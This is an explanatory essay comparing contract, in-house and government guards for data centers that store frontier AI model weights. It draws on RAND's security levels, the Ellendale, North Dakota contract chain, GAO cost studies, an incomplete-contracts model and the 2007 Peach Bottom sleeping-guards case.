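# Contract, In-House or Government Guards for AI Model Weights

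## Who guards AI model weights today

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who loads them onto suitable computers can run the model. Some companies publish their weights, but others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. The secret weights are stored in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. Often a company other than the one that trained the model (the developer) owns and runs the data center, and it may pay a security firm to supply the guards.

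Much of the public discussion about protecting weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. RAND argues for protecting weights in particular mainly because they are so expensive to produce, citing reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids having to pay for that computing, assemble the data and work out the methods. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, though the weights themselves may reveal it.

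A developer loses control of a model once a single copy is stolen. A developer that sells access can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it can't monitor or cut off a thief. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so recovering a stolen copy would not show that it was the only one. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, though no frontier developer has publicly confirmed an outright theft of its weights.

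The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) run to terabytes, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice or block. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion study of techniques and design know-how, notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. Guards can do very little to prevent that kind of leak, though they can help stop someone from carrying out a disk.

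### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Guarding appears at every step after the first:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Guarding in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever the cloud provider's data center already has |
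| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | More guarding, by people and by digital systems; a log of all access; no devices near the machines |
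| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Much more guarding again, supervision of everyone inside, rigorous inspection of devices |

These benchmarks specify how much guarding is needed but not who should employ the guards. They also treat insiders, people whose jobs give them access to the site or its systems, unevenly. (Companies disagree over whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.) RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 but left them out of the threats that level must protect against. A data center could therefore have guards and reach SL2 without a plan for one who takes a bribe.

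RAND offered the levels as a rough guide and said they were not meant as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Companies and researchers nonetheless use the scale as a common vocabulary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an AI evaluation group, found provisions on weight security in eleven company policies. Some firms have adjusted the levels. In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. Anthropic's 2026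 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The recommendation is not binding, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

Estimates of the companies' current security are informed guesses. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group, the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few doing some SL4 work and some well behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier companies broadly at SL3. If that is right, their defenses are suited to stopping criminals and disgruntled employees, but a capable state would probably get through.

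Opinion has changed most about SL5, the top level. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with the aim of making SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models is already possible with proven technology. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so for now it suits national security and emergency work better than a commercial service with millions of users.

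### What guards can and cannot do

A guard at a data center checks who comes in, escorts visitors, watches cameras and responds to alarms. The SL5 draft shows how demanding this work could become. Every entrance to a protected room would have a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Guards would have to respond to alarms within five minutes where secret material lies in the open and within fifteen where it is in approved containers, limits that Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules for rooms that hold US intelligence secrets. Two authorized people would have to be in the room at all times. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearances, including vendors, would need a continuous escort by someone who has it.

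Under that last rule, a guard without the top clearance could patrol the fence and staff the front gate but would need an escort inside the protected rooms. The top clearance requires a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, interviews with the applicant and references, and a new check every thirteen months. No developer has to follow the draft, and the draft itself expresses doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the states it considers.

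Most ways of stealing weights don't bring the thief near a guard. RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories, and only one category covers unauthorized physical access, from slipping past entry controls to an armed break-in. Digital attacks can start far from the guarded building. The breach of LastPass, a maker of password software, began through an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. A separate RAND list has 19 controls for protecting weights, and only one mentions guards, along with badges and surveillance. The rest are mostly encryption, network restrictions and limits on who may use which system.

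Authorized technicians are a different problem because they will pass the guard's badge and access-list checks. To counter insiders, RAND mainly recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and routing the remaining access through software that resists copying. A guard may still notice a forbidden device in a bag or a technician in the wrong room at 3 a.m., but cannot tell from watching someone type whether the commands are legitimate.

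Guards still matter. Spending on one kind of defense does not make up for a gap in another, as RAND stressed, and physical access can undo much digital protection. RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Thiergart and colleagues observe that the commercial threat models for some chips meant to protect weights while a model runs exclude physical attacks, so the protection depends on someone keeping attackers away from the chip.

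Guards have a harder time telling who belongs in a shared building. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in September 2026 described a site in Ashburn, Virginia, owned by the data center company Digital Realty. The site employs about 50 people, but up to 120 may be there at once, because contracted security staff and customers' employees also work there. Competitors' machines stand side by side in unmarked cabinets and cages. Guards at such a site have to distinguish authorized people they don't know from people who shouldn't be there, and some of the authorized people work for companies that would gain from seeing a competitor's machines.

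### Three kinds of employer

Contract guards work for a security firm, which recruits, trains, pays and dismisses them and supplies them to a client, usually by the hour. The client sets out what it wants in a contract. In-house guards work directly for the organization whose site they protect. Government guards work for the state, whoever owns the site.

The term "in-house" can be ambiguous when the building is leased. A data center operator runs the building that houses the computers. A cloud provider owns or leases computers and rents out their use, sometimes in its own buildings and sometimes in an operator's. If the operator hires guards directly, they are in-house for the operator but not for the AI developer whose weights they protect. Dropping a security firm therefore doesn't necessarily tie the guards more closely to the developer, because that depends on which company hires them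 instead.

### The chain of contracts at Ellendale

Ellendale, North Dakota, has one of the few AI data centers whose guarding arrangements are almost fully public. In August 2025 Securitas USA (2025), part of a large security company, announced that it would hire 40 people to protect a new data center there. The jobs included account manager, supervisor, security officer and "flex officer". Applicants had to be at least 18, with a high-school diploma or its equivalent, basic computer literacy and the ability to read, write and speak English. Supervisors and the account manager also needed experience in leadership or security. The officers would help with access control, patrol the perimeter and learn to use separate software systems for the doors and cameras. Securitas promised paid training that would lead to a state security license, and wanted to finish hiring by September 15.

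These are minimum requirements in a recruitment notice, so they show little about the people Securitas eventually chose. The notice doesn't give the wage or the length of the training, and it describes no background checks beyond any the license requires. Still, these requirements are far below the top clearance in the SL5 draft.

Securitas's client is Applied Digital (2026), which designs, builds and operates the campus under the name Polaris Forge 1. By July 2026 the campus had 175 megawatts of capacity in service, out of 400 under contract. Applied Digital leases the space to CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specializes in AI, and does not run AI models there itself. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* described the first two leases, which run for 15 years and should bring Applied Digital about $7 billion. The trade publication Capacity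 reported that a later lease for another 150 megawatts raised the expected total to roughly $11 billion.

The guards and the tenant seem to be in the same building. The *Applied Digital* entry in Baxtel's data center directory lists the first building that CoreWeave leases at 9685 87th Ave SE. The Securitas announcement lists 9685 "8th Ave. SE", which is probably a misprint. The dates also fit, since the first part of that building was ready for service in late October 2025, about six weeks after the hiring deadline.

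It is less clear whose models run at Ellendale. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Ellendale ND* page, part of the research group's directory of large data centers, names CoreWeave as the owner of the chips and estimates their computing power as equal to about 93,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It lists the user as "OpenAI (speculative)", which does not establish that any frontier model's weights are there. Knowing that CoreWeave is the tenant does not identify the user either, because CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model providers use its services, and it had 49 data centers in March 2026. Anthropic signed a multi-year agreement with CoreWeave in April 2026 for capacity in US data centers, but the Greek news site Liberal.gr, reporting the deal, named no location. If a frontier model does run at Ellendale, a copy of its weights is there, because a computer has to hold a model's weights to run it.

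If one does, the developer has a contract with CoreWeave for computing, CoreWeave has a lease from Applied Digital, and Applied Digital has a service contract with Securitas. Three contracts separate the developer from the guard's employer, and the guard's employment contract is a fourth. CoreWeave may well post its own people inside the halls it leases, in which case the Securitas officers are only the outer layer. But a developer that wanted a say in how Securitas screens its recruits, or to know how many of them left last year, would ordinarily have to ask CoreWeave to ask Applied Digital to ask Securitas.

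The chain would be shorter if someone else employed the guards. If Applied Digital hired them itself, two contracts would still stand between them and the developer, and if CoreWeave did, only one would. Guards on the developer's own payroll would need permission from both companies to work in the building, and government guards would answer to the state, outside the chain. Any developer whose weights sit in such a place therefore has to ask who should employ the guards (a security contractor, one of the companies in the chain, or the government) and how much it can find out about them when it may have no right to inspect the firm that hired them.

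## The case for contract guards

Some of the largest data center owners already use contract guards. Securitas manages more than 8,500 people at over 400 Microsoft data center sites, according to *Raising the bar for Microsoft datacenter security*, an article Securitas wrote with Microsoft. The US government also uses contract guards at many of its offices. The Federal Protective Service (FPS), which is responsible for thousands of federal buildings, used them at 2,500 of those buildings in fiscal year 2024. The guards cost almost $1.7 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

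Security firms and their clients give similar reasons for using contract guards. A contract guard usually costs the client less than an employee would, and the client can add or cut hours at short notice. The security firm also handles recruiting and scheduling, which a company that builds data centers may never have done for guards. During a building boom, a firm that already has recruiters and trained guards can staff a new site sooner than an operator that has neither.

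### What clients told GAO

The best public comparison of contract and in-house guards is probably GAO's *Federal Facility Security* (2011). GAO interviewed officials from nine federal agencies and executives from ten private companies and associations in commercial real estate, entertainment and hospitals. None were from the data center industry. GAO chose them partly because they had experience changing how they staff their guards, and it warned that the results do not generalize.

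Interviewers asked open questions about the benefits and challenges of each guard model. Two analysts then sorted the answers into categories and counted how many of the 19 organizations raised each one.

| Issue | Contract guards | In-house guards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Benefit, cited by 7: possible savings, including on health and retirement benefits | Challenge, cited by 8: possible extra cost of salaries, benefits and overtime |
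| Managing staff | Benefit, cited by 10: the client can raise or lower hours quickly | Challenge, cited by 9: more personnel and performance management |
| Choosing guards | Challenge, cited by 5: ensuring quality and up-to-date certificates | Benefit, cited by 7: more control over hiring and background checks |
| Developing and keeping guards | Challenge, cited by 8: keeping a steady workforce that knows the site and the client | Benefit, cited by 9: more control over training, and more loyalty |

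A count of seven means that seven organizations raised the point, and the other twelve may have agreed, disagreed or not thought of it. Still, organizations mentioned flexibility more often than cost as an advantage of contract guards, even though people usually describe outsourcing as a way to save money.

Eight of the nine agencies used both kinds of guard, so few of these officials were arguing for using only one kind. GAO concluded that either could work if the agency managed it well. But GAO collected experiences and opinions and did not measure how well either group kept intruders out. Covert tests are better evidence of that.

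### What a post costs

Staffing a guard post, such as a gate or a control room, around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. GAO counted 1,760 working hours a year for a typical federal employee, after annual and sick leave, so each post needs 8,760 ÷ 1,760, or about five employees. At that rate, the 40 people Securitas set out to hire at Ellendale could cover about eight posts, or fewer if the supervisors don't staff posts themselves.

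In September 2010, average base pay was $36,822 a year for a federal security guard and $48,737 for a federal police officer. At those rates, five guards cost about $184,000 a year in base pay and five police officers about $244,000. Benefits, overtime, training and equipment cost extra.

Several federal officials told GAO that buying guards by the hour saves money because the agency no longer needs spare staff to cover leave and training. The agency does save on its own payroll, but the security firm still has to find roughly five people for the post and will include the cost of their absences in its price. The client saves money overall only if the firm can cover the post more cheaply, for example by giving guards less leave. A guard with only two weeks off works 2,000 hours a year, and at that rate 4.4 people can cover the post. The firm could also share a reserve of guards among several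 clients, which is easier in a city than at an isolated site in North Dakota.

Most of the savings, though, seem to come from lower pay and benefits. The average contract guard earned $24,450 in 2009, about a third less than the $36,410 average for guards employed by the federal executive branch, but these averages don't show how much of the gap is due to outsourcing. An executive at a private hospital that had switched to contract guards estimated an annual saving of about 36%, much of it from no longer paying for health care, retirement and other benefits. The hospital is a better guide to data centers than the federal agencies are, because it was not tied to federal pay scales, but the figure is only one executive's estimate. Several people GAO interviewed warned that low pay makes it harder to build a qualified force. They advised clients to write minimum wages and training into the contract,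 which would presumably reduce the saving.

The Smithsonian Institution, which runs US national museums, reported a similar saving. It could staff five posts with contract guards for the price of three with federal guards, a saving of 40% per post. But the contract guards watched collections and helped visitors inside the museums, while the federal guards screened people at the entrances. Some of the saving may reflect an easier job, so the discount on identical posts might be smaller.

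A client pays the security firm's bill, which is well above the guard's wage. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2010), David Wright, president of the union for FPS officers, put the average price of an FPS contract guard at close to $40 an hour. At that rate, a round-the-clock post costs about $350,000 a year, nearly twice the base pay of five federal guards. Adding GAO's figures for health benefits (about $5,900 per employee) and ordinary retirement benefits (about 14% of salary) brings the cost of the five federal guards to roughly $239,000. Five police officers with the most generous retirement terms would cost about $346,000. On these numbers, contract guards aren't obviously cheaper.

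But the sums omit training, equipment, supervision and overtime. They also compare average federal guards with FPS contractors, many of whom carry guns. Wright estimated that replacing contractors with federal officers would cost an extra $20,000 to $25,000 a year per full-time position. He was arguing for the change and had no reason to exaggerate its cost, so his testimony is fairly good evidence that contractors were cheaper. The size of the gap is less certain, because Wright also gave a total increase of almost $600 million for about 7,000 positions, or around $86,000 each, which doesn't fit his other estimate.

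### The Army's two years

The Army's experience shows how the savings can disappear. After September 11, 2001, the Army sent many soldiers overseas and needed replacements at the gates of its US bases. Congress had mostly prohibited contract guards at domestic bases since 1982 because it worried about their quality, commanders' control over them and their right to strike, but it now lifted the ban temporarily. By the time GAO published *Contract Security Guards* (2006), the Army had awarded contracts worth nearly $733 million for guards at 57 bases.

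About $495 million of this went to two firms without competition. The Army's analysis showed that the contracts it had opened to bids cost about 25% less per guard, yet it hired the same two firms for 37 more bases. In 2002 it had also replaced its own guards one for one without working out how many each base needed. Security firms can reasonably answer that these were the Army's mistakes, but a data center operator in a hurry could easily make both.

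In fiscal year 2009 the Army compared the cost of keeping contract guards with the cost of hiring its own. GAO reported that contract guards would have been cheaper for the first two years after a switch, but in-house guards would be cheaper over time because the initial spending on training, equipment and uniforms would end. The Army already had enough administrative staff to handle the extra work, but a young data center company might not. Even so, two years is short compared with the 15-year first leases at Ellendale. If the Army's result applies to data centers, the cost argument supports contract guards during construction and the first years of operation, and weakens after that.

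It carries over only if the employees stay, since each replacement also needs training and a uniform. Organizations in GAO's sample reported losing 10% to 35% of their in-house guards each year, and generally thought turnover was much higher among contractors. The Veterans Health Administration, which guards its hospitals with its own police, spent about $7,800 on basic training for each officer. At that price, training replacements for a force of 40 would cost about $31,000 a year if 10% left and $109,000 if 35% did.

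### Numbers that rise and fall

Flexibility looks like a stronger reason than cost to use contract guards, at least while a site is being built. Allied Universal's *Security Built for the Data Center Lifecycle*, a sales page from a large security firm, describes how the work changes. During construction, guards deal with crowds of contractors and a shifting perimeter. As the building comes into service, they help issue badges and set up the access system. Afterwards, they do routine patrols, monitor cameras and handle visitors. An operator that hired enough employees for the busiest months of construction might have to dismiss many of them later, whereas a security firm can move its guards to another client.

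Allied Universal also promises trained guards at short notice and software that tracks patrols by GPS. It claims more than 20,000 hours of specialized instruction for very large data centers, but it is hard to judge how well any of the guards were prepared without knowing how many shared those hours.

Clients as well as vendors provide evidence that contractors can supply extra guards when needed. The Federal Protective Service, which protects federal buildings, required its contractors to keep a reserve for sudden needs, with a recommended size of at least 10%. It used contract guards to give the tax authorities more protection after an attack on their office in Austin, Texas, in 2010. Casinos and theme parks told GAO that they mainly used their own guards but brought in contractors for New Year's Eve and large concerts. A data center could similarly keep a small permanent force and a contract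 for extra guards in emergencies.

Clients can also have a poor contract guard removed from the site quickly by asking the firm, whereas dismissing a federal employee may involve performance reviews and appeals. This advantage is probably smaller for a private operator, which can usually dismiss its own employees more easily than a federal agency can.

### Speed, and what it can cost

Demand for guards is growing quickly. The United States has more than 4,000 working data centers and nearly 3,000 more planned or under construction, according to IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience*. Job advertisements that mention both physical security and data centers have nearly quadrupled since early 2020, according to figures from the jobs site Indeed reported in *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026). After drones hit Amazon data centers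 in the Middle East in March 2026, an executive at Salute, which supplies guards and other services to data centers, told Bloomberg Government there had been "an incredible uptick" in inquiries (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026).

An organization with no guard force may struggle to build one at this pace. One federal agency told GAO that recruiting and hiring a guard took 99 to 120 days. Securitas gave itself about a month to find 40 people for Ellendale. Federal hiring rules don't bind private companies, so an operator could probably hire faster than the agency, but it would still have to set up recruitment, training and scheduling before the first shift.

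The Army also wanted guards quickly, and it offered its first contractors bonuses partly to get them to the gates within 90 days. To save time, it let guards start work after a local records check while the national check continued, sometimes for more than two years. The local check relied on applicants to list their past addresses and other names honestly. In 2005 the Army discovered 61 guards at one base with records relating to criminal offenses, and 28 at another. One of the guards had an active warrant and was arrested on duty.

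Some of the blame lay with the Army. At one base, nobody had requested national checks for any of the 128 guards hired over two years. The contractor failed to request them at first, and the base officials who took over the task said no one had told them about it. Army managers defended letting guards start early as the fastest way to staff the gates. An in-house force could do the same, but a client that pays a firm to fill posts quickly and does not check its vetting gives the firm a reason to skimp on it. Because a single theft of AI weights can't be undone, a delay of several weeks for proper checks may well be worthwhile.

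A client that hires a security firm still has some managing to do. Amazon advertised for a specialist in Oregon to manage security vendors and train workers, at $24 to $42 an hour. GAO found that several Army officials responsible for monitoring contractors had skipped required weekly inspections because they lacked resources. If a client needs people to supervise the security firm properly, their pay should be counted as part of the contract's cost.

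### Which posts to give contractors

The agencies in GAO's 2011 sample often dealt with doubts about the quality of contract guards by giving them the lower-risk posts. The Smithsonian moved 70 interior posts to a security firm and promoted some of its own guards at the riskier entrances, which it said also helped keep them from leaving for better-paid federal jobs. The Pentagon's police agency put federal officers at the Pentagon itself and contract guards at less sensitive buildings.

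At a data center the riskier posts are deep inside, near the computers that hold the weights, whereas at a museum they are at the doors, where visitors are screened before they reach the galleries. Someone who gets through a data center's outer gate still has to enter the computer rooms. An operator following the Smithsonian's reasoning would therefore assign contractors to the fence, the parking lot and perhaps the front gate, and its own employees to the posts near the computers.

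The Justice Department did not divide its posts in this way. It protected its headquarters and other high-risk buildings with highly trained, armed contract guards, all of whom had previous law enforcement experience. The government had deputized them as special deputy US marshals. Contract guards therefore need not be inexperienced or confined to minor posts. A client can require police experience, more training or a security clearance, and the Pentagon's agency required a secret-level clearance for some of its contractors. GAO did not report the price of the Justice Department's guards or any measure of their performance, so the example shows only that a demanding client can get such guards, and presumably has to pay for them.

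FPS required much less of its contract guards, who needed a high-school diploma, among other things, but no police background. The requirements Securitas advertised at Ellendale are much closer to FPS's than to the Justice Department's.

Large clients can also persuade a security firm to change its practices. In 2024 Microsoft asked Securitas to meet Microsoft's target of a 55% cut by 2030 in emissions from the services Securitas provides to it. Securitas had promised a 42% cut across its business. It moved most of the way towards Microsoft's target and set up a committee for the Microsoft account. A client with that much influence can probably also get a firm to change its background checks, though the results may be harder to measure. But Microsoft is a very large customer and deals with Securitas directly. A developer at the far end of a chain like Ellendale's would have far less influence.

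## The case for guards employed by the company

A company that employs its own guards can hire, train and dismiss them without going through a security firm. Employees may also be more loyal, as some people told GAO. An employee who expects to stay at one site for years probably has more reason to learn who belongs there than a contract guard whose firm may soon move them to another client.

A security firm that charges a fixed hourly rate keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it profits from spending less on things the client can't see, such as checking recruits' references carefully. A company that employs its guards directly can still skimp on them, but it then bears the extra risk as well as keeping the savings.

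### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled this argument mathematically. They asked when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should pay a private firm, and applied the answer mainly to prisons. The same reasoning works for a company choosing between employing its own guards and paying a contractor for them.

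The model is about contracts that are incomplete because the parties cannot specify every important aspect of quality or prove it in court. A guard contract can specify the number of guards, their hours and their qualifications. It is much harder to specify how closely a guard should check a badge near the end of a twelve-hour shift, and harder still to prove that a guard didn't check it closely enough.

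In the model, a manager runs the service for an agreed price. After signing, the manager can work on two kinds of idea that the contract doesn't cover. One kind cuts costs but usually lowers quality, and the other raises quality. The client can see what the manager has done but can't prove it in court. If a change needs the agreement of both sides, they bargain and split the gain equally.

A contractor controls the operation, so it can cut costs without permission, but it has to strike a deal with the client to earn anything from an improvement. An employee needs the employer's approval for either. An employee is also easier to replace, because the employer could hire someone else to carry out part of the employee's idea. In the model, λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the employee is harder to replace. The employee gets λ/2 of any gain, so an irreplaceable employee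 (λ = 1) gets half and others get less.

Suppose the manager of a guard force has two ideas. The first is to hire cheaper, less experienced guards. This saves $100,000 a year and takes $20,000 worth of the manager's effort, but it makes a theft slightly more likely, which costs the client an expected $90,000. The manager and client together lose $10,000. The second idea is a better way to check what technicians carry out of the building. It is worth $60,000 to the client after expenses and takes $25,000 worth of effort, for a net gain of $35,000.

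A contractor both hires the cheaper guards and introduces the better checks. It gains $80,000 after effort from the cheaper guards, while the client bears the harm. It gets half of the $60,000 benefit from the better checks, which leaves it $5,000 after effort. Together, the contractor and client gain $25,000 from the two changes. A client that expects the cheaper guards can insist on a lower price, but this only changes who bears the $10,000 net loss they cause.

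An in-house manager doesn't bother with the cheaper guards. The saving exceeds the harm by only $10,000, and half of that doesn't repay $20,000 of effort. An irreplaceable manager still works on the better checks, so the total gain is $35,000. A manager with λ = ½ would get only a quarter of the $60,000, which is less than the effort costs, and does nothing. The table shows the total gain in four cases:

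| Case | Contract guards | In-house guards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper guards do $90,000 of harm; in-house manager is irreplaceable | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Same harm; in-house manager has λ = ½ | $25,000 | $0 |
| Same harm and λ = ½, but nobody has an improvement to offer | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Cheaper guards do only $10,000 of harm; λ = ½ | $105,000 | $70,000 |

These figures are invented, and in the full model the manager chooses how much effort to make. Let c(e) be the saving from effort e on cutting costs, b(e) the harm to quality, and β(i) the value of improvements from effort i. The manager adds effort until another dollar's worth brings in exactly one dollar. With a prime marking that extra return, the conditions are:

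| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both sides together | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The contractor's condition omits the harm b′, so the contractor cuts costs too much. The employee considers that harm but gets only a fraction of any gain, and so does too little to cut costs or improve quality. Contractors therefore always cost less to run, but their quality may be higher or lower.

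Contracting is better when cost-cutting does little harm, or when there is little to cut and employees have weak incentives. If the harm nearly cancels the saving, in-house provision is better, provided that improvements are unimportant or employees have almost as much reason to make them as a contractor would. Hart and colleagues favored contractors for garbage collection and in-house provision for maximum-security prisons. They also favored contractors for weapons, because a buyer can test a weapon against written requirements.

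Guarding weights looks more like guarding a prison than collecting garbage. A thief needs to succeed only once, so the harm from a badly chosen guard could easily exceed the wages saved, and it is hard to see what large improvement a contractor would bring in return. This is a judgment about the sizes of b and β, which nobody has measured at a data center.

The prison evidence was also thin. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the state thought the prisons might have counted injuries differently. At an immigration detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the operator ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified types of worker, but ESMOR could still hire people who had previously guarded warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the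 police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training terms, an ordinary breach that the immigration agency might have stopped if it had done all it could to enforce them.

The model probably overstates the problem because it assumes that the client and the contractor are stuck with each other. A data center can change security firms, and a large firm that does poor work risks losing other clients too. Hart and colleagues accepted that competition usually strengthens the case for contracting. But the risk of losing clients only gives a firm a reason to provide good guards if clients can tell good guards from bad.

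### Why a clean record says little

Clients can rarely tell how good their guards are, because thieves seldom test them. Suppose someone tries to break into a site about once in ten years, and that good guards stop nine attempts in ten while poor guards stop half. Over a five-year contract, the site has about a 95% chance of no theft with good guards and about 78% with poor ones, so five years without a theft is only weak evidence that the guards are good. The evidence is even weaker for model weights, because the owner may never notice that someone has copied them.

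This is worse than the situation in the model, where the client could at least see quality. A contractor can't expect extra money for an improvement the client can't see.

Regulators of nuclear plants partly get around the problem by staging attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2009) reported 172 such exercises over a period ending in 2007, including two in which a vital target was damaged or destroyed in simulation. But an exercise can't show whether the guards are awake on an ordinary night. Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had no findings against it in an April 2006 exercise, but five of its guards were filmed apparently asleep eleven months later.

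### Peach Bottom, 2007

Exelon owned the plant, and the security firm Wackenhut supplied the guards. Between patrols, guards waited in a "ready room", where they could read, eat or relax but had to be able to respond to an attack. One guard filmed colleagues there on four days between March and August 2007. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified ten "inattentive" guards in the videos, all from one of the plant's four teams. According to the inspection report that NRC (2008) sent to the Senate, none of the ten admitted to inspectors that they had been inattentive or had seen anyone else being inattentive.

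The guard who filmed the sleepers did tell people. According to a chronology by NRC (2007), the guard showed the videos to a maintenance technician at a children's baseball game in April. The technician told a supervisor, who said the guard should go to the security supervisor. In June the guard told a field supervisor, who passed the sleepers' names to the lead supervisor. Later that month, supervisors told the guard to stop bringing video devices into the protected area.

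By then the NRC had also received a warning from a former Wackenhut security manager. He wrote in March that guards were exhausted from overtime and twelve-hour shifts, took naps of ten minutes or more, and woke each other to answer radio checks. He suggested hidden cameras, including in the areas where guards waited. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later examined how the agency handled the letter and found that staff doubted it partly because they had failed to substantiate earlier complaints. The former manager had asked the NRC not to contact him, and it didn't, though he later said he would have supplied names if it had.

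The NRC instead asked Exelon to investigate. Its request left out the detail about guards waking each other and the suggestion to watch the waiting areas. Two Exelon investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team on the videos, and never visited the ready room. Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the concerns. The NRC made a follow-up call about radio checks and closed the file on August 22. Nineteen days later, the New York television station WCBS called to say it had a video.

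The radio checks show what an incomplete contract can miss. Answered calls are easy to record, and the guards did answer, but that didn't prove they were attentive. Supervisors could hardly surprise anyone in the ready room, because the door was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside. Covert observation might have worked, but NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) noted that some of the former manager's suggested tactics could endanger inspectors, for instance by startling armed guards.

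The lapse was less dangerous than it looked in the videos. The guards in the ready room were a response force with no duty to detect intruders. Each carried two communication devices, and radio calls came every 15 or 30 minutes. NRC inspectors concluded that the guards' behavior weakened some layers of defense but did not significantly degrade the plant's security. The agency rated the failure as low to moderate in significance and later proposed a $65,000 fine, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*.

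After the videos became public, Exelon announced on September 26 that it would replace Wackenhut with its own force, which took over on November 1. That five-week changeover was much quicker than the federal hiring times that GAO reported, and about as quick as Securitas planned to be at Ellendale. Exelon managed it partly by rehiring Wackenhut guards, though not the one who had made the videos, according to a newspaper timeline reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *'Sleeping Guards' in the local news*. In December, Exelon decided to bring security in-house at all ten of its nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *Exelon to replace security force at nuclear plants* noted that Exelon's review had found no concerns at the others.

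### Would employees have stayed awake?

Peach Bottom fits the model only loosely, though it is often the kind of story people have in mind when they distrust contract guards. Wackenhut saved nothing when a guard dozed off. It could have saved money by employing too few guards and relying on overtime, as the former manager's letter might suggest, but Exelon's review found that average hours were below the NRC's limits. The clearest refusal to spend money came from Exelon, the owner, when one of its committees turned down $150,000 of further renovations to the ready room in April 2007. The NRC later listed the room's poor conditions among the contributing causes. The refusal may not have been decisive, however, since Exelon moved the guards to a larger room with a more moderate temperature in July, and three more were filmed dozing in August.

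NRC inspectors blamed Exelon for not overseeing the contract properly and Wackenhut for not supervising its guards. Guards said they were afraid to raise safety concerns. Wackenhut did run a reporting program, and in April 2007 it disciplined several guards on a different team who had covered up unacceptable behavior, so it was not simply ignoring misconduct. Direct employment would have removed one layer between the guards and the plant's managers, but it would not have made guards willing to report their friends. The maintenance supervisor who let the matter drop does not seem to have been part of the guard force.

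The switch doesn't settle the question either, because Exelon made other changes too. By the time of the NRC's *Closure of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Confirmatory Action Letter* (2008), it had also rotated guards between posts, retrained supervisors, improved the waiting areas and added ways to keep guards alert. The NRC found that guards had become more willing to raise concerns. Any of these changes could explain that, as could months of unusually close attention from the NRC.

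In-house guards fall asleep too. In 2007 an NRC inspector found a guard sleeping at the Indian Point plant in New York. The guard worked directly for the plant's owner, carried a sidearm and had already rotated through two other posts that day. Peach Bottom had another lapse in January 2011, when a supervisor twice failed to check on a guard's alertness, according to an NRC letter quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Security Falsification Violations Reported At Peach Bottom Nuclear Plant*. Exelon presumably still employed the guards directly.

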